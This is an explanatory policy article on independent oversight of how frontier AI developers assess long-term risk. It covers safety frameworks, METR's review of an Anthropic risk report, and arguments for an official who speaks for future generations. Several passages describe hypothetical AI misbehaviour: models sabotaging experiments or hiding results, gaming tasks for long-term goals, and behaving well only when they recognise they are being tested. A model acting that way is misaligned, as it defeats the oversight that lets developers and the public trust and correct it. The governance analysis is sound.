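# Independent oversight bodies for long-term risk assessment by AI developers

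## What an independent overseer of long-term AI risk would be

An independent overseer of long-term AI risk would be a public official, or a small commission, with the legal power to inspect companies that build advanced AI and to report on how they weigh dangers to people not yet born. The role would combine two older ones, those of an ombudsman, who investigates how an institution has treated people and publishes the findings, and a future-generations commissioner, whose job is to protect the interests of people who will live later. The United Nations University counts such commissioners among the "guardians" of future generations, and gives Wales, Hungary and Finland as examples.

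The companies in question are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, older automated systems make predictions for a specific setting, such as hiring or criminal justice, while a frontier model can perform a wide range of functions. That breadth fits awkwardly with the usual kind of oversight, which is divided by industry, with separate inspectors for hospitals and banks.

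Long-term risk is the chance of harm that arrives decades or more from now, such as a waste store leaking in 2300, or of harm that begins sooner but that nobody can undo, such as the loss of a species next spring. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* distinguishes ongoing risks from emerging ones. People have lived with ongoing risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics, for some time and understand them fairly well. Emerging risks may be unlikely today but become much likelier later, and scientists understand them less well. The chapter lists AI as an emerging risk. It starts from the premise that future generations are under-represented.

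Ireland has an ombudsman for children, a group with little political voice. The Ombudsman for Children's Office describes two statutory functions in its *OCO Submission Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026): promoting the rights and welfare of children, and investigating complaints "made by or for children" about public bodies, schools and voluntary hospitals. The words "or for" let an adult bring a complaint that a child cannot. An ombudsman can normally call for files, question officials and publish a report, but usually cannot give orders.

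### Seven kinds of body and one decision

Auditors, evaluators and regulators differ in ways that determine which questions a company is asked, though people who argue about AI oversight often use the terms almost interchangeably. The table gives the typical form of each body, but statutes vary and real institutions often mix the types.

| Kind of body | What it asks | What it may demand | What it may order |
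|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Did an institution treat someone wrongly? | Files and explanations, usually under a statute | Nothing; it recommends and publishes |
| Regulator | Does the company obey the rules? | Whatever the law lists, such as records and inspections | Changes, fines, sometimes a halt |
| Auditor | Does conduct match a written standard? | Records, within the terms of the engagement | Nothing; it can withhold approval |
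| Third-party evaluator | What can this model do, or do these safety measures work? | What the developer agrees to | Nothing |
| Resident inspector | Is today's work going as it should? | Daily sight of the site and staff | Little alone; the regulator behind it acts |
| Accident investigator | Why did this harm happen? | Evidence and testimony after the event | Usually nothing; it recommends |
| Advisory council | What do experts know about the problem? | Usually nothing | Nothing |

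Suppose a frontier developer decides to let its models do most of its AI research. The models will take over from its researchers in choosing experiments. They will also run the experiments and write most of the code that trains their successors, while the researchers read a weekly summary. Senior managers meet, look at some test results and conclude that the danger over the next twelve months is low.

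They may well be right about the twelve months. The long-term worry is that a small flaw in one model's aims could pass to the next. After enough rounds, nobody on the staff might understand the research well enough to take it over from the models, and people born in 2060 would live with the outcome.

A regulator would first check whether the plan breaks a rule. If the law's duties apply to the release of a model, changing who does the research breaks no rule, and the regulator has no reason to investigate. If the law covered internal research, the regulator could stop the plan, which no other body in the table can do alone. It would still be judging the plan against an existing rule. Whether full compliance with that rule would keep people safe in 2060 is a question for the legislature, and a regulator can do its job well for years without raising it.

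An auditor would check whether the company follows its safety framework, its published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. If the framework requires two signatures and a written risk assessment before models take over research, the auditor would check that all three are there and in order. This is useful because, as an opinion piece in Accounting Today points out, a policy differs from a log showing that a check happened on a given date with a given result. But the auditor would take the framework as given, and would not ask whether the company looked past its next few products when it set the threshold. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for audits that also examine the incentives inside AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing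 us all. No pressure*. Auditors who did so might at least notice if the people setting the threshold had no reason to consider risks as far off as 2060.

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests models or reviews safety claims, usually by agreement with the developer. Its staff would give the model questions and scenarios to see whether it sabotages experiments or hides its results. They would probably have little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, was due to have five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

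More time would not close the gap in the invented case, though, because the company's plan concerns models that do not exist yet. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current AIs are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. But testing today's model does not settle how much drift, over five or ten successors, later generations should have to inherit.

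*From Principles to Rules* (2024) raised the idea of stationing some regulators permanently in developers' offices. A resident inspector would probably be the first outsider to notice if researchers stopped reading the weekly summaries, which is a real advantage over someone who visits once a year. But the same closeness is also a weakness, because the handover would happen in many small steps, each acceptable at the time, and daily inspections don't require anyone to ask which step is the last that people could still reverse.

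An accident investigator for long-term AI risk would so far have no accident to investigate. Air crash investigation works well because there will be another flight, and the lessons of one crash make the next less likely. *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say* (Route Fifty, 2022) reports a proposal based on the same logic, for a public repository of AI incidents from which developers could learn. This approach fails when the harm cannot be undone, so a society has to ask in advance which mistakes it cannot risk making even once.

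An advisory council could take a decades-long view more easily than any of the others. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that would convene experts to assess the main questions about advanced AI. Such a council might well write the best available chapter on AI systems that do AI research, but it would not examine what a particular developer's managers decided or whether they considered later generations.

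An ombudsman asks nearly the right question, which is whether the people who decided gave proper weight to the people affected. With the right statute, an ombudsman could also demand the minutes of the meeting. But people affected in 2060 may not be born yet and so can't complain now. The office would therefore need the power to open an inquiry without a complaint, known as own-initiative investigation, and a law naming future people among those it serves. It would also need authority over private companies, since much ombudsman work concerns public bodies. The European Ombudsman's suggestions in *Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability in Commission’s use of AI*, for example, concern how the European Commission uses AI in its own decisions.

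### What people have proposed

Several proposals borrow the ombudsman's name or method, and nearly all of them are designed to handle complaints from living people. In Russia, a deputy speaker of the lower house asked the digital ministry to create an AI ombudsman who would take complaints about automated decisions and help settle disputes before they reach court (www1.ru, 2026). A New York City bill, *NYC Council Introduction 919* (intro.nyc, 2026), would set up an office inside the city's consumer department to receive complaints and recommend enforcement. The Australian consumer group CHOICE, in its *Submission to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Discussion Paper*, backed a digital ombudsman and an AI Commissioner with a full range of regulatory powers. These offices could do a lot for someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan, but none of them would have an obvious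 reason to investigate the invented case.

New York City has also come closest to holding the kind of conversation an overseer would have with AI developers. Its Public Advocate, Jumaane Williams, is an elected watchdog over city government, and in October 2026 he questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google at a council hearing. According to the Public Advocate's *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders About Dangers and Safeguards* (2026), he asked them which guardrail they would push back against hardest. An overseer with investigative powers could then have checked their answers against the companies' files.

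Other proposals would give overseers stronger powers. Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, as allAfrica reported in *Kenya*, would create a commissioner who could inspect AI systems, summon people, obtain records on notice and issue enforcement notices. Those who refuse to comply would face fines of up to five million shillings or two years in prison. In Britain, the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single statutory body that can impose sanctions. Its reason, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, is that developers deal with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily, and regulators cannot test a model before release or block it. A bill from the American congresswoman Pramila Jayapal goes furthest. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* describes round-the-clock federal oversight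 and government approval before release, which would combine the roles of regulator and resident inspector. The proposed bodies are effectively regulators, and the accounts of them mention no duty to people not yet born.

When an overseer has power, it also matters who appoints them. In February 2024, a witness told Canadian parliamentarians that the country's proposed AI commissioner should be an independent officer, and that moving some of the commissioner's powers to an independent tribunal would be second best (openparliament.ca, 2024).

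*Who Can Say No?* (2026) instead proposes a private foundation that would publish judgements on who really controls frontier AI. A satisfactory answer from a developer would include a named person, a date and a number. It would also describe a stop that somebody has used or had independently tested, or admit that neither has happened. The invented company would find it uncomfortable to be asked who can halt its automated research, at what measured level, and whether anyone has tried. The foundation would have no legal power to compel answers, so it could judge only those it receives.

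Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust superficially resembles an independent overseer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded an earlier version of the company's safety policy, counted the trust as an additional oversight body because the company consults it on policy changes and sends it reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards. But the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, and receiving reports falls far short of investigating. Under the graded policy, executives who had decided to deploy a model informed the trust before doing so.

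Some public offices already have future people in their remit. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) pointed to commissioners for future generations when it argued that an AI governance institution needs a mandate longer than an election cycle. The best-established is the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, and Price, in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*, calls Wales the only country with a statutory role of this kind. According to the commissioner's *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), the governing Act covers 55 public bodies, and most of the commissioner's listed powers are to advise, encourage and promote. One of them covers advice to "any other person" whose actions may serve the Act's goals, so an AI company could ask the commissioner for help, but no listed power would oblige the company to accept it. In the *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025), the commissioner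 describes a formal review of how the Welsh Government was applying the Act as "the strongest use of my powers".

*Cymru Can* (Khub, 2024) lists AI as an area of focus in the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales's strategy to 2030. In November 2026 the commissioner, Derek Walker, asked the Welsh Government to stop approving new AI data centres until it had issued national guidance. He cited a poll in which 66% of people in Wales worried about the centres' effect on resources such as water and energy. *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* (Price) reports that his concerns were energy, water, climate and local communities. He did not raise concerns about what the AI models themselves might do, and he accepted that Wales cannot determine the global direction of AI.

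The United Nations is further from turning principle into a working office. In September 2024, member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations and took note of a plan for a Special Envoy, but the post is empty. The UN's official progress page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, marks the envoy's terms of reference as complete. According to Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, the UN's budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025, and the appointment was still on hold in August 2026. Even a funded envoy would have had no investigative role. SOIF's *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, citing the terms of reference, lists the envoy's tasks as helping governments and UN agencies apply the declaration. *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, by Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, proposes connecting the declaration to AI through a foresight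 network and a stewardship council, which would study long-term consequences and advise. It does not propose that either body inspect companies.

As of early December 2026, no known body combines the power to investigate, authority over private AI developers, and a duty to people not yet born. The Welsh commissioner has that duty and some power of review, but only over public bodies. Kenya's commissioner would be able to investigate, perhaps including private AI developers, but would have no duty to people not yet born.

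The invented case shows why the missing office would need a mandate that names later generations. Without one, its staff would spend their time on the living people who write in. It would need legal power, because a private company could otherwise decline to answer, and access to the minutes and research logs behind the weekly summary. It would also need expertise, which is hard to get. The Irish Ombudsman for Children's Office, which is due to gain new powers under European AI law, has already asked its government for technical help and more money to use them. The office would also need independence, which is easily weakened. A California legislator told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want the companies to let them back in.

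Finally, the overseer needs some power to get its findings acted on. In 2025 the Welsh commissioner recommended a commission to examine AI's impact on public services, the workforce and digital infrastructure. The Welsh Government (2026) marked the recommendation "Not applicable", citing an advisory group and ethical guidelines it already had.

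## How AI developers assess long-term risk today

An overseer who opened an inquiry at a frontier developer today would mostly read safety frameworks and risk reports. The company writes its safety framework in advance, as rules for models it may not have built yet. In a later risk report, it argues that the danger from its current models is at some stated level, such as "low". Anthropic's risk report for February to July 2026 is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists.

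### From a named danger to a release decision

A framework consists largely of if-then promises. In an example from Anthropic (2026), if a model knows enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company should add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. When Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, models did little more than chat, but the if-then form let the company plan for dangers that did not yet exist.

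In the summer of 2026, OpenAI assessed whether its Astra model had reached Critical, a threshold for cyberattack capability already set in the company's framework. A model reaches this threshold when, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI ran its tests in early August and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. After gathering more evidence, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra met the threshold.

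Astra could still be released after crossing the threshold, but it needed stronger safeguards first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI took 25 days to decide whether Astra had crossed one, and Anthropic has had similar trouble with biological risks. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

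OpenAI now also holds safety reviews well before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two required reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff and another before it reaches outsiders. The first matters a good deal for long-term risk because a developer could hand its research over to its models, like the invented company described earlier, long before the public sees them.

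### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's framework is the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. All three address, in some form, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

| Developer | Main harms listed | Period covered | Who decides |
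|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misalignment; automated research; chemical and biological weapons | Models as they stand when the report comes out, with a new report every three to six months | Executives; a company trust can ask for outside review |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI that improves itself | Each stage of a model's life, from training to release | Company staff, with an internal advisory group and a board committee above them |
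| Google DeepMind | Misuse of dangerous capabilities; misalignment and automated AI research, treated as one area | Development up to broad release, with early-warning tests | An internal governance body |

Developers' lists of core dangers differ. Anthropic's August report leaves out cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found this odd in a year of AI hacking incidents, although he understood the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to include.

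Everyone in the right-hand column is part of the company's own governance. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Google DeepMind's internal body must approve a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) before a broad release. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the April update overall but called its new governance section thin.

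As the middle column shows, all three companies time their assessments by models and releases, with little reference to calendar years. That is sensible for a weapon that someone could build with next month's model, but awkward for distant harms. No stage in the process requires anyone to work out what the company expects its decisions to mean for people in 2060.

### Where distant risk gets in, and where it drops out

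The frameworks address long-term risk mainly as loss of control. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic separates reversible threats from irreversible ones and argues that its safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe of either kind. It also concludes that its models are "very unlikely" to have serious bad aims that nobody has noticed.

That conclusion rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and direct tests of their behaviour. Two of them support a rating of "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely", but only if they don't share a flaw. Anthropic lists one possible shared flaw among the limitations, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well only when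 it knows it is being tested, several of these lines of evidence could be misleading.

The other starting point for assessing long-term risk is automated AI research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* explains the worry through the work of Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought. He suggests that fewer than a hundred top human researchers may be driving the biggest advances today. If an AI system could do their job, a company could run thousands or millions of copies. Those copies would design better systems, which would speed up the work again. Estimates based on interviews with AI researchers put the possible speed-up at between two and twenty times. Other risks would then arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them.

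Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated research that can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, which the policy describes as "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years at ..." (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter piece with an AI co-author). Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so hiring more staff or buying more chips would not count by itself. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

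Some harms never get a threshold, and others lose the one they had. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead handle it through its terms of service, by restricting political uses and watching for violations. OpenAI's reason, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which thezvi found unconvincing. Manipulation has since reappeared, alongside loss of control, in the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law. Legal pressure may therefore be the reason it returned.

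A slow loss of human influence is even harder to assess this way. Companies, courts and ministries could each hand a few more decisions to AI every year until, after twenty years, nobody remembers how to take them back. Testing one model's abilities would miss this, because no single model would have crossed a threshold at any point. The closest thing in Anthropic's reports is an estimate of what the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices, which covers the whole industry but doesn't account for change over decades.

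Ahead of its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors in a filing that AI-driven research could become hard for "any individual or group of humans to understand and control" (quoted in Zinner). To address this, it plans to record all its critical development work and have AI search the records for trouble. That could catch hidden sabotage, but it would be less effective against a handover that managers had approved one step at a time, because every entry in the record would look authorised.

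### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Until February 2026, outsiders could look up the conditions under which Anthropic had committed to pause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level.

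Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be so ambiguous that crossing one would make a weak case for asking rivals or governments to act as well. American politics had moved towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Some of the protections needed for very capable models might be impossible for one company to build. For example, the research institute RAND describes its highest standard of model security as "currently not possible". If Anthropic stopped alone, it might fall behind, which the company thinks would be bad for safety.

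The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI points out that the company lowered none of its existing protections. The company also added the risk reports and a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals, which it promises to grade openly. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. An overseer could check a goal like that fairly easily.

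People still argue about how binding Anthropic's old promise to pause was. The person who led the rewrite of the policy wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had reserved the right to do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The post also concedes that readers easily got the impression of a firm promise to pause even if other companies did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a critic replied that the old policy read as unconditional and that employees had never described it to him as depending on other companies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thought it better to drop the commitment openly than to break it quietly later, but concluded that Anthropic now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic.

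The critics' argument is stronger, at least from an overseer's point of view, because an outsider can show that a company broke a promise to stop. In April, Anthropic (2026) restated in version 3.1 of the policy that it is free to stop, which is not a commitment it could break.

Anthropic used that freedom in November 2026, when it put off training its next frontier model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI has also paused some training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. These are real sacrifices in an industry where a few months separate the leaders. But a reviewer judging whether six weeks was enough would have no earlier promise to measure it against.

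### How outsiders grade the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a written reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

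Low marks are partly to be expected when a young industry is held to the standards of an old one. But the researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most of the companies could therefore improve a lot by adopting practices already in use elsewhere in the industry.

Companies scored lowest in the areas that matter most for the distant future. Most scored near zero on searching for unidentified risks. The researchers wanted protections against loss of control, but companies typically described open research questions instead. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Without a stated limit, a reviewer can't tell whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently losing control of an AI system would be acceptable.

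The study has limits, which its authors acknowledge. They graded what companies had written, so a developer with a good document and careless staff would score well. They checked whether commitments were present more than how good they were, and some scores depended on judgement. They also finished before Anthropic's rewrite and Google DeepMind's update. The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, uses 33 indicators in six areas to assess companies' wider safety practices as well as their frameworks, but it covers the frameworks in less detail.

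### METR's review of one risk report

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, checked one argument from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report against evidence the company had not published, which the graders could not do.

Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its argument was roughly that AI research, the field it knows best, can serve as an early warning for other fields. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that the model was nowhere near automating AI research and that the risk from automated research in general was very low.

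METR began its official review on 6 March. Anthropic gave a small METR team an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for faster progress, and the questions from a staff survey. METR already had five passages that were missing from the public version of another Anthropic report, along with answers to more than two dozen questions, from an earlier review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed no text.

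The weak point in Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic used it because the model had already passed most of the formal tests, so these could no longer show what it was unable to do. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would therefore have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was one in a thousand.

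Five of the sixteen participants had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressured them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a no even though that person had never directly answered the question.

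The reasoning also had flaws that better survey questions would not have fixed. Anthropic had treated full automation of AI research as the point where the danger starts. METR suggested that progress could speed up enormously before then, if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people kept only the overall direction. The invented company's researchers, with their weekly summaries, would be in much the same position. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, which Anthropic had mostly assumed.

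Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it did not think Anthropic had shown this and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the months Opus 4.6 had been in public use without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field. This is reasonable for this model but worrying as a general method, because some of that evidence became available only after Anthropic had released the model, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

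METR published two versions of its review and recommends the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the survey result to say that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR therefore withdrew its complaint about how the company had presented the evidence, but it still judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic is not known to have published a separate reply.

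By August, Anthropic was addressing the problem METR had raised, that progress could speed up without full automation. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less confidence, and said, based on leading indicators, that progress was speeding up by less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had since been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at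 both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

A separate METR assessment, released the same day, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). The threshold falls within that range, so even reviewers with deep access could not say for certain which side of it the company was on. Other outsiders can check less, because Anthropic removed a lot from the version METR could publish. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

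Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not name those models or say how much acceleration it expected from them. An earlier version of the same filing had warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November Anthropic had added that this had happened to it before.

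## The case for an official who speaks for future people

The argument for such an official runs in five steps.

1. AI developers' choices can harm people who are not yet born.
2. Those people cannot vote, refuse to buy, sue or complain.
3. Competition and short planning periods lead developers to give them too little weight.
4. Elections, markets and liability law do not correct this.
5. A dedicated official would correct some of it at an acceptable cost.

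Philosophers and political scientists have argued over most of these steps for decades, usually with governments and the climate in mind. Only some of their conclusions carry over easily to AI companies.

### Harming people who do not exist yet

*Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), an essay by the political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy on the Blog of the APA, argues that future people will have rights once they are born, and that this already limits what anyone may do today. This is its reply to the objection that the first step fails because people who don't exist have no rights to violate. A builder who leaves the fire exits out of a nursery school wrongs the children inside, including those born after it was built.

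The non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, is harder. Large decisions affect which people are born as well as how they live, because they lead people to take different jobs, move to different towns and have children with different partners. Suppose the invented company from earlier lets its models take over its research, and by 2060 people have lost any real say over what AI systems do. If the company had refused, many of the people alive in 2060 would never have been born. As long as their lives are worth living, it seems those people can't claim that the company made them worse off. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, sets out the same puzzle using energy policies that run down resources.

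González-Ricoy thinks most philosophers believe the problem can be overcome. One way is to treat the duty as owed to a type of person rather than a particular person. For example, a landlord owes a safe boiler to whoever the tenant turns out to be, even if a different advertisement would have brought a different tenant.

Utilitarians can also avoid the problem by comparing whole outcomes, which doesn't require them to identify a victim. Thompson objects that this gives most citizens less reason to act, since they are moved by the thought of making somebody worse off. Some versions of the theory would also favour an ever larger population living ever poorer lives. The landlord's answer is probably enough for setting up an office, because a law can protect whoever is alive in 2060 without specifying who they will be.

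Another objection is that people today shouldn't have to make sacrifices for future generations, who will probably be richer. Thompson replies that inherited knowledge is poor compensation for massive, irreversible harm, including damage to political institutions, which depend on habits and public confidence that people may never rebuild. The objection is stronger for AI than for climate change, because AI might create the wealth as well as the harm. But wealth would be of limited use to people who had lost control of the AI systems producing it.

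### People with no way to object

The 1987 Brundtland Report on sustainable development, quoted in González-Ricoy and Rey's *Enfranchising the future*, said that future generations "cannot challenge our decisions". They also can't put pressure on a company as customers. For this reason, Anderson's *Protecting the Interests of Future Generations* doubts that "ombudsman" is the right word, and finds the role closer to that of an executor or someone who holds a power of attorney. These comparisons are loose, because an executor deals with one person's affairs and this official would deal with large questions of policy.

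Courts have partly worked around the problem. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children sue over logging licences on behalf of their own and later generations, and the court's environmental rules now let any Filipino citizen sue on behalf of future generations. In 1997 Chile's Supreme Court struck down the approval of a $350 million logging project under a constitutional right that it read as also protecting future people. In the Netherlands, the Urgenda Foundation won a 2015 ruling ordering the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% by the end of 2020.

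So future people can sometimes be represented in court, but in each of these cases somebody alive chose to act for them, and the dispute was over something a government had done in public. González-Ricoy and Rey add that courts often dismiss climate cases as political questions and struggle to trace causes well enough to assign liability. An AI developer might also never disclose a decision to hand research over to models, in which case outsiders couldn't challenge it.

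Young people could perhaps stand in for the unborn, since they will live with today's decisions for longest. Some reformers want parliaments to reserve seats for them. The average parliamentarian worldwide is 53, about twice the median age of the population. González-Ricoy and Rey are doubtful, because young people may prefer climate policies that help them within their own lifetimes, such as flood defences, over emission cuts that mostly help people later. Studies also disagree on whether the young care more about the future than the old do. Young people are a poor stand-in for people living in the next century, though a decent one for those living around 2060, when today's 20-year-olds will be in their mid-fifties.

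### Why companies and voters might both get it wrong

Thompson distinguishes bias against future people, which he calls presentism, from ordinary short-sightedness. Short-sighted people harm their own later selves, so showing them that harm may be enough to change their behavior. With presentism, the people who would make the sacrifice are not the people who would benefit, so appealing to self-interest doesn't work. The same distinction applies to companies. Investors have strong reason to correct a developer that neglects its own position in 2035, but much less reason to correct one that protects its own position while harming people who will never be its customers.

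*Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* describes a similar mismatch for catastrophic risks in general. Whoever reduces such a risk bears much of the burden, while the benefits spread across the world and to people not yet born. In the AI industry, a developer that holds back also risks losing ground to rivals, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its commitment to pause. Short planning periods add to the problem, since nothing in the leading developers' frameworks requires anyone to think about 2060.

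Developers do sometimes hold back, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026, so competition doesn't determine everything they do. But these delays are weak evidence of how much weight developers give unborn people, because a catastrophe next year would also hurt the company and its staff. The evidence for this step in the argument is mostly indirect, because outsiders rarely know what managers say in meetings. An official who could read the minutes might discover that the step is wrong.

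Politics has its own version of the problem. Thompson gives four reasons why democracies neglect the future:

- People prefer what is close at hand, and politicians are people.
- Democratic theory tells representatives to listen to those whom a law affects, which in practice means those alive to report on it.
- Fixed terms push even conscientious politicians towards results that arrive before they leave.
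- Older voters are numerous, and policy tends to favour them.

In *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, Caney adds that the same habits lead governments to fail people already alive, whose long-term interests they also have a duty to protect.

Yet democracies do better by future generations than autocracies in areas such as forest preservation, public finances and early childhood education, according to the Blog of the APA. MacKenzie, in *Ourselves in Time*, thinks that good democratic practice, which makes people work through their differences together, might itself help societies balance present concerns against future ones. Even Thompson credits democracies with resisting zealots who want one generation to suffer for the glory of the next.

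All this is a good reason to keep democracy, but only weak evidence that democracy is enough, because democracies can do better than autocracies and still do badly. Moreover, governments make decisions about forests and budgets, but a company's decision to automate its research may never come before a parliament.

Liability law is supposed to influence private choices like that one by making companies pay for the harm they cause. But when the harm appears forty years later, a lawsuit can succeed only if a claimant can prove what caused it and the defendant still exists, so a developer that expects neither has little reason to fear being sued.

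Perhaps a good ordinary regulator would be enough to protect future people. González-Ricoy and Rey make a comparable point about climate lawsuits, which can often succeed on behalf of living people alone because the damage is now so close. Many of the worst AI scenarios are near-term too. A regulator who protected living people from a catastrophe in 2028 would also protect later generations, even without a duty to consider them.

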